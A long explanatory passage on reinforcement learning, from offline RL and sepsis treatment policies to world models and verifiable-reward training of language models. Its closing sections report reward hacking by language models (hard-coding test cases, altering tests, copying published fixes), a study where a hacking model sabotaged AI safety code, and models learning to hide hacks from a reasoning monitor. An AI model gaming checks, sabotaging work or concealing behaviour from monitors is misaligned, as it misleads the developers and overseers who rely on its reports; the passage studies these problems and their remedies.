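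This greatly reduces human work, although the robot began with 50 demonstrations of each task. The reduction also depends on being able to undo each task, which is easy after closing a drawer but not after brewing coffee or cutting a vegetable.

Companies with many robots can divide the practice among them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their attempts to improve one shared policy, without new human demonstrations. Success rates reached 93.3–99.2% on five tasks. For phone packaging, the rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

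### Why Q-learning fails on fixed records

A hospital can't let a program try random doses on patients, but it has records of what doctors did and what happened next. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record like this, with no new trials. Q-learning can learn from data that another policy produced, but it tends to overrate actions that are missing from the record when applied directly.

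Suppose there are ten possible actions in a state, each worth 5, and the record contains only three of them. The network estimates those three correctly. It has no data for the other seven, and its estimates for them are typically off by 2 in either direction. The highest of these seven estimates is about 2.7 too high on average. Q-learning uses the maximum, so it passes this error on to the previous state, where the same thing happens again. Over ten such states in a row, the errors add up to about 27, ignoring discounting.

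An agent that can act would soon try the overrated action, get less reward than it expected and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't make that correction. Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup demonstrated the problem in 2019 by training two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of experience. The agent that collected the data learned well, while the other did far worse because it could not test its own estimates.

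Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, deliberately lowers the estimates for missing actions. It adds a penalty to the usual training error:

α [log Σ e^Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The sum runs over all actions. The penalty is large when some action has a much higher estimate than the recorded one. Suppose the recorded action has an estimate of 5 and an action missing from the data has an estimate of 7. With α and the step size both equal to 1, one update on the penalty lowers the missing action's estimate to 6.12 and raises the recorded action's to 5.88. After a second update, the recorded action has the higher estimate, at 6.44 compared with 5.56. The ordinary Q-learning update moves the recorded action's estimate back towards 5, because the data contain that action's result. The missing action's estimate stays low because there are no data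 to raise it again.

Another approach is to keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data, as the KL penalty keeps a language model close to its reference model. Amin and colleagues give the formula for the best policy, which is the same as for language models but with the advantage in place of the reward. If the old policy took one of two possible actions 10% of the time, and that action's advantage is 1 higher than the other's, then with a penalty weight of 1 the new policy takes it 23% of the time. An action that the old policy never took keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated advantage.

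This caution means the agent can't discover a treatment nobody has tried, but it can still do better than any single record by combining parts of several. If one driver took a fast route from A to B and a slow one from B to C, and another did the reverse, an offline agent can learn to take the fast route on both stretches. Behaviour cloning would copy each driver about half the time.

Recorded data doesn't need a reward for every step. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), a report from Tencent, describes how an operator steps in when a robot is failing, returns it to an earlier point and completes the task. Training then compares the failed attempt with the successful one and favours the successful actions, without a reward model or a critic.

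### Judging a policy from old records

Even a cautious policy needs a test, and for a medical treatment the test has to come before anyone uses it. Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from records that another policy produced. The standard method, importance sampling, gives each record a weight:

weight = product over all steps of π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

where π is the new policy and μ is the one that produced the record. The estimate is the average of weight × return. Records that the new policy would be likely to produce count for more, which makes the estimate correct on average. The trouble is how much it varies.

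Suppose each record consists of T choices between two options, made by tossing a coin, and the new policy is a fixed plan that names one option at each step. A record matches the plan with probability 1/2^T. If it matches, its weight is 2^T, and otherwise its weight is zero. Suppose also that every record has a return of 1, so that the correct answer is obviously 1. The mean and variance of weight × return are then

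mean = (1/2^T) × 2^T = 1

variance = (1/2^T) × (2^T)² − 1² = 2^T − 1

For 20 choices, the variance is about a million. With 1,000 records, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them matches and the estimate is 0. If one matches, the estimate is about 1,049. An evaluator would need about 105 million records to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In this example, the estimate is then 1 whenever at least one record matches. But if the returns differ, the estimate depends entirely on the few records that match, and it is no longer correct on average.

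### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical case is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often give patients with sepsis intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses.

The researchers took up to 72 hours from each of about 17,000 intensive-care stays, divided that time into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five of vasopressor. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. With so few states, they could estimate the transition probabilities from the records and calculate the best policy directly.

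They then evaluated this policy on about 79,000 stays at other hospitals, where its estimated return was higher than that of the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to those the policy recommended.

The first objection is that a large database can provide very little evidence about a particular policy, because few records may match its recommendations at every step. A 72-hour stay has 18 steps. If doctors chose the recommended action 70% of the time at each step, only 0.16% of full-length stays would match throughout, or about 28 out of 17,000. At 50%, there would probably be none.

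More records wouldn't supply the missing information. Doctors see things that the database doesn't contain, such as how a patient looks, and they give more drugs to patients who seem worse. A patient whose doses were far from the recommendation may have been unusually ill to begin with. The low mortality among patients with matching doses could then be due to their being less ill rather than to the treatment.

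*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman et al., 2018), which Komorowski co-authored, describes sepsis policies of this kind that recommended very little treatment for the sickest patients, which could kill them. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many died anyway. The algorithm had almost no data on withholding treatment, so it rated that option above one with known bad results. This is the same error as in the example with ten actions.

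Komorowski and colleagues took precautions, such as leaving out treatments that doctors had rarely given in a particular state. Their results are a good reason to study the recommended doses further, but they don't establish that following the policy would save lives. A randomised trial could establish this, because patients would be assigned at random to receive the recommended doses.

Policies for narrower questions are easier to evaluate. If a policy makes only one choice between two options, and doctors chose evenly between them, half of the records match it. The missing information about patients is still a problem.

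### The Dreamer algorithms

Records can also train a world model, in which an agent can try actions that are not in any single record. Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed the best-known series of such agents, called Dreamer, since 2019. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
2. The world model compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list, the reward and whether the episode ends.
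3. An actor and a critic learn from imagined sequences, which start from stored situations and usually last about 15 steps.

Predicting a short list of numbers takes much less computation than predicting every pixel, so the agent can predict thousands of sequences at once. The critic estimates the return beyond the last predicted step.

DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, used one set of settings for more than 150 tasks. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human play. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues used an earlier version to teach a physical four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour, with no simulator and no resets.

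Imagined sequences are short because errors accumulate. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong. A sequence of 15 steps is correct 86% of the time, but one of 500 steps only 0.7% of the time. For example, the model might predict an image in which a robot's gripper passes through a cup, and it then has to predict what follows from a physically impossible situation.

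Training also draws the policy towards the model's errors. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit these errors to inflate its estimated return. If a model wrongly predicts that closing the gripper beside a cup picks it up, the policy can learn to close the gripper there. A physics simulator has the same weakness, but its rules apply everywhere. A learned model learns only from its data, so its predictions are least reliable for actions missing from that data, as in offline Q-learning.

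The usual remedy is to run the new policy in the real environment, add the results to the data and retrain the model, which is why Dreamer keeps returning to its first step. This is practical for robots, but in medicine it brings back the original problem, because a patient has to receive the untested treatment.

### World models for robot arms

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (February 2026) compared a world model with a conventional simulator. Their world model takes the robot's planned movements and an image of the scene, and generates a video predicting what the camera would show. GPT-4o scores the video, giving a reward of 1 if the task looks complete and 0 otherwise. The policy, a vision-language-action model, makes eight attempts from the same image and learns with GRPO.

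The simulator was SIMPLER, which imitates the same type of robot and its surroundings. Each policy had 50 trials per task on real robots:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Training in SIMPLER | Training in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an aubergine in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |
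| Average | 28.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

The policy trained in the world model did better than the one trained in SIMPLER on three of the four tasks, even though it had not trained on these tasks at all and the SIMPLER policy had practised in copies of the test scenes. Sharma and colleagues also had the policy copy its successful attempts in the world model, without reinforcement learning. That version averaged only about 29%, so the world model's extra data can't explain the gain on its own.

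This comparison counts against Vedder's preference for traditional simulators but doesn't refute it, because the two kinds of training differed in more than their source of experience. The starting policy had a low success rate in SIMPLER on every task except closing the drawer, so the researchers used a shaped reward when training in SIMPLER. SIMPLER is also only one simulator, and Choi and colleagues reached 75% on other tasks with conventional simulations of 100 varied scenes.

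*Achieve What You Imagined* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) uses two models. One generates a video of the task together with the movements that are supposed to produce it, and the other, a separate world model, predicts what those movements would really do. After training on demonstrations, the first model's video showed a completed task in 50% of cases, but the world model predicted that the accompanying movements would complete the task in only about 9%.

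They used this disagreement to define a reward. The reward is higher when the predicted result of the policy's movements looks like the imagined video, and when the final image looks like a photograph of the finished task. Both video predictors stay fixed, so the policy can raise its reward only by changing its movements. Training needed no new trials on the robot.

| Task | Successes before | Successes after |
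|---|---|---|
| Closing a laptop | 11 of 50 (22%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Putting a toy duck in a basket | 57 of 60 (95%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 21 of 90 (23%) | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| Stacking four cups | 10 of 30 (33%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Average of the four rates | 43.4% | 75.1% |

The improvement on three of the tasks is far too large to be due to chance. Successful attempts also became faster on average. Each task still needed between 40 and 200 demonstrations, and the goal photograph works only for tasks with one recognisable final scene.

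Qiao and colleagues also tracked the policy's performance inside the world model as it learned to close the laptop. The reward rose throughout training, but the share of attempts that a classifier judged successful peaked after about ten updates and then fell. This resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found in language models. Qiao and colleagues suspect that the policy had moved beyond the situations the world model could predict well. If so, its real performance may not have declined, but confirming that would require more trials on the physical robot.

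## Language models trained on tasks a program can check

Mathematics and programming tasks avoid most of the difficulties of working with robots and patients. The environment is software, so there is no reality gap, and a training system can start thousands of copies at once and delete each one after use. A program computes the reward, called a verifiable reward, by comparing an answer with the known one or by running unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code produces the right outputs. A pretrained language model also solves some of the problems before reinforcement learning starts, so it can learn even from a sparse reward.

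### One training step on one problem

Suppose the problem is to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360, and the stored answer is 24. A training step with GRPO then works as follows:

1. Attempt: the model writes 16 solutions, which differ because it picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities.
2. Score: a program reads the final answer of each solution and gives 1 for 24 and 0 for anything else.
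3. Compare: if 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of +1.732 and each wrong one −0.577.
4. Update: training changes the probability of each solution's tokens in proportion to its advantage.

Suppose five of the solutions began by factorising 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, and four of those five reached 24. The other eleven listed the divisors one by one and missed some. The factorising solutions' advantages sum to 4 × 1.732 − 0.577 = 6.35, and the others' sum to −6.35. If a single parameter controlled the choice between the two methods, averaging over the 16 solutions and taking a step of size 1 would raise the probability of factorising from 31% to 40%. Real steps are much smaller and combine many problems, but they work the same way, without anyone labelling factorising as the better method.

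Problem difficulty matters because a group of attempts that all get the same score provides no information. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing a success, compared with 73% for a group of 64.

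### DeepSeek-R1

The first large case with open documentation was R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned to reason without any human-written solutions to copy. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and trained it with GRPO, using 32 questions per update and 16 attempts per question. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to putting the reasoning and answer in the right format.

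Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also became much longer. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although it wasn't directly rewarded for either. When Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum solution length to 65,536 tokens late in training, both accuracy and length jumped.

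R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, Guo and colleagues therefore added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and further rounds of training on other tasks. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks when training R1 because it had found that policies exploit them during long training runs. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, it used reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was not much better at those tasks than the company's previous model.

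A longer version of the report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the usual setting for its advantage estimates, but nearly as well with λ = 1, which relies least on the critic. The report also mentions that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's training partly selected among reasoning methods that the pretrained model could already produce.

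### Rewards from a proof checker

A program that checks only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. A proof checker verifies every step and rejects invalid ones. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used a proof checker called Lean to train AlphaProof at Google DeepMind. The state is what Lean shows as still to be proved, and an action is a command, or "tactic", that carries out one step of the proof.

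AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, so shorter proofs get a higher return. When a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts. A split into parts of 3 and 8 tactics has a return of −8 and a split into parts of 5 and 6 has −6, which encourages the agent to divide problems evenly.

Far fewer problems are written in Lean than in the ordinary language of textbooks, so Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about one million ordinary-language problems into 80 million formal statements. Translation errors did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. As in AlphaZero, a network guided a search, and the results of the search trained the network. This stage used about 80,000 chip-days on Google's specialised processors.

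For hard problems, AlphaProof can continue training after it receives the question. A language model generates simpler or more general variants, and AlphaProof practises on those before trying the original again. The table shows how many problems it solved with different amounts of computation, on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a university competition:

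| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with practice on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with practice on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The setup in the last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first and solves about twice as many problems. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one, after two to three days of practice on each. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal.

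Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question. For the IMO, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Using a checker therefore still requires specifying the goal correctly, in the formal statement.

### A training run in 2026

Many leading companies don't disclose how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of those models' progress comes from reinforcement learning. The Chinese company Xiaomi published unusually full details in October 2026. Its report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), covers a model with about a trillion parameters and a smaller one with 310 billion.

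Each update of the larger model used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts, or about 25,000 attempts. These contained 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, an average of more than 100,000 per attempt, because the model was mostly working as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. About 68% of the tasks involved programming. The rest included office work, visual design and finding security flaws.

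Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, from 58.4% to 72.6% and cost $2.6 million. It raised the smaller model's score from 48.7% to 65.7% for $0.9 million. For the larger model, generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the network for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. Less than two years earlier, DeepSeek had found software tests too slow for large-scale training. Xiaomi's system reduces waiting by pausing unfinished attempts while it updates the model, then resuming them.

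### The efficiency dispute

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, October 2025) compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so every token comes with a correct answer. Ord estimates that pretraining provides up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits per token for most of the training. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 0.0001 bits per token for an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and at most 0.000001 for an attempt of a million. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same computation.

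Xiaomi's run falls in this range. With 128,000 tokens per attempt and 3 bits per pretraining token, pretraining provides about 380,000 times as much information per token, although detailed grading adds some information to the run. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or two-thirds of a megabyte. By Ord's estimate, its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens provided about eight million times as many bits.

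Yet training on those few bits raised R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 percentage points. Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others. He attributes the success to reinforcement learning teaching narrow skills in depth. He predicts that as companies rely on it more, models will improve less on subjects outside their training.

Defenders of the method reply that most of the bits in pretraining have little to do with the task. Predicting the exact wording of a forum comment barely helps a model fix a bug, whereas a test result concerns exactly the skill the developer wants. Pretraining has also already done most of the learning. If a model knows 50 equally likely ways to approach a problem and only one works, identifying that one takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, vastly fewer than it would take to learn English from test results.

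This reply explains why language models can improve within tens of updates, while an Atari agent that starts with random weights needs millions of steps. In Sharma and colleagues' robot experiment, training a model to copy its own successful attempts did far worse than reinforcement learning, even though copying provides a target at every step. The reply fits this result, but a count of bits can't explain it. Ord's count is more useful for explaining why long tasks take so much training to learn and why the method depends on a strong pretrained model.

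The sharper disagreement is about whether more reinforcement learning will continue to pay. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares two graphs that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gains per tenfold increase are therefore

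answering: (80 − 20) / 2 = 30 points

training: (66 − 33) / 2 = 16.5 points

Ord rounds the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute to half the gain from a tenfold increase in answering compute. Matching a 100-fold increase in answering compute therefore takes a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. A later graph covering o1 and its successor o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which agrees well with this estimate.

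Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because it was a tiny part of that cost. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining increases the total by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. In November 2025 Ord expected cheap scaling to end for this reason after reinforcement learning grew by another factor of 10 to 100.

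Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that a few points on OpenAI's graphs are weak evidence, and that better algorithms can change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computation. The cost of answering at a given level of ability also falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. This decline weakens Ord's claim about lasting costs, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself scales well.

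Overall progress can't settle the question either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup roughly coincided with the turn to reinforcement learning. But companies changed many other things in the same period.

Three kinds of measurement would help:

- Scores at a fixed answer length, for models with known and widely different amounts of reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's scores rose with training cost, but its models also used more tokens, so better use of each token may account for only part of the gain.
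- Scores on subjects outside the training tasks. Xiaomi tested its coding agent with three sets of tools that it hadn't trained with, and average success rose from about 50% to 66%. This shows transfer to new tools but not to new subjects.
- Success over many attempts, before and after training. If the original model can solve a problem once in 100 tries, reinforcement learning may only make an existing ability more reliable.

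Evidence is mixed on whether training still helps when a model gets many attempts at a problem. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that several trained models beat their original versions on a single attempt, but the originals solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts. By contrast, after training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions couldn't reach even with far more search. Its training was much longer and more varied, which may explain the difference.

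### Reward hacking by language models

Tests check only a sample of what a program should do. If the tests for a squaring function try only 3 and 5, code that just returns 9 for 3 and 25 for 5 passes but fails on 4. Language models sometimes write special cases like this. They also alter the tests, end the program before the tests run, or find the answer somewhere in the environment.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set. On the research tasks, the model could often see how the scoring worked.

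Some tests use impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

| Impossible tasks | Instruction against hacking | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
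| Using a computer's screen | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where a model can usually succeed honestly. They do show that an instruction alone is an unreliable remedy. The instruction nearly halved hacking by Mythos Preview on programming, but Opus 4.6 hacked slightly more often with it on the computer tasks.

Learning to hack a reward can also change a model's behaviour outside the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming environments that it could exploit. As it learned to hack, it began to behave badly in unrelated tests. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in conversations but not in all agent tasks.

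Telling the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable reduced its other bad behaviour by 75–90%, though it still hacked. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate hacking with breaking rules. This remedy limits the wider damage but doesn't improve the model's code. The experiment deliberately used exploitable environments and taught the model about hacks, so the 12% isn't an estimate for commercial models.

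Another approach is to monitor the model's written reasoning. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of one kind of hack, while a monitor that saw only the actions caught 60%. But when they penalised the model for reasoning about hacks, it learned to keep hacking without revealing this in its reasoning. The reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting hacks than as part of the reward.

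Xiaomi's models had learned to cheat on bug-fixing tasks by downloading a newer version of the software and copying the published fix. To prevent this, the engineers blocked network access, deleted later versions from the project's history and removed leftover files that contained the solution. They then had a separate agent search for more loopholes, and repeated the process until it found none. During training, a grader looked for further hacks and set their reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, but with 25,000 attempts per update, that could still mean up to about 500 hacks per update, plus any the grader missed.

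When Xiaomi trained models with tests as the only reward, the models increasingly wrote code that hid errors, accepted invalid inputs or changed settings just for the evaluation. This code was more likely to pass the tests but harder to maintain.

### Grading what tests miss

*MiMo-V2.6* describes a way to discourage such code: a grader, itself a language model, compares all the attempts at a task and ranks those that pass. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass, so each of the 8 has an advantage of 0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. If the grader gives half of the passing attempts a quality factor of 1 and the others 0.5, their advantages become 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying both by 4/3 restores the original total, giving 0.67 and 0.33. Each better solution now has twice as much influence as each of the other passing ones, and failed attempts can't benefit from tidy code because only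 passing attempts are ranked.

In a comparison on programming tasks, models trained without this grader wrote longer and longer attempts until many reached the length limit. With the grader, attempts grew longer only slowly, and the pass rate kept improving through 52 updates. Models trained with the grader also tended to make code changes that were smaller and easier to maintain.

Many tasks have no test that a program can run. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) found that researchers who train models to describe code often reward similarity to a reference description. This takes little compute, but it measures shared wording better than correctness. For example, "The function deletes old files" and "The function never deletes old files" have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings.

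A rubric divides a judgement into smaller questions. For a report on company expenses, a program can check whether the total matches the database, and a language model can judge whether the report explains an unusual payment. Xiaomi's engineers used yes-or-no questions of both kinds. They revised questions when repeated judgements disagreed, and tested whether the rubric would reject false solutions they had written to look correct. Agreement between judges isn't enough, since several models can make the same mistake.

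A reward can also accurately measure the wrong thing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches stored copies of web pages. If a copy is out of date, a checker that uses it will reward the agent for confidently reporting an old fact.

Conversations are harder still because the environment includes a person. For example, developers can have a second language model play a customer who wants to change a flight, while a program checks whether the final booking in the database is correct. This makes the reward verifiable, but there is still a reality gap because real customers forget details, change their minds and lose patience. An agent trained with a simulated customer that never loses patience may learn to ask too many questions. Barber and Denain found growing interest in training on such conversations.

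### The cost of building environments

Each environment needs realistic software, a set of tasks and a reliable grader. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. According to SemiAnalysis, a website copy used to train agents often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. A high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000.

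At these prices, the 1,568 tasks in one Xiaomi update would cost between $0.3 million and $3.1 million, while the entire training run cost $2.6 million. This explains why Xiaomi automated much of the work. For programming tasks, its system starts with a past change to a public project, and a language model writes a description of the problem if none exists. The new tests must fail before the change, pass after it and give the same results in eight runs. A model then attempts the task four times, and another model looks for correct solutions that failed the tests and wrong ones that passed.

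Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that spending too little on tasks costs more than it saves. It estimates that each task uses $480 of computation per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells training environments, so it benefits from high prices. The estimate assumes 64 attempts per task, a number it attributes to DeepSeek-R1, but the DeepSeek-R1 report gives 16. With 16 attempts, the figures fall to $120 and $600.

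Even so, the computation wasted on a faulty task can cost more than making the task did. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main difficulty was maintaining quality as the number of tasks grew. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to check their work, including whether they had a language model write the tasks.
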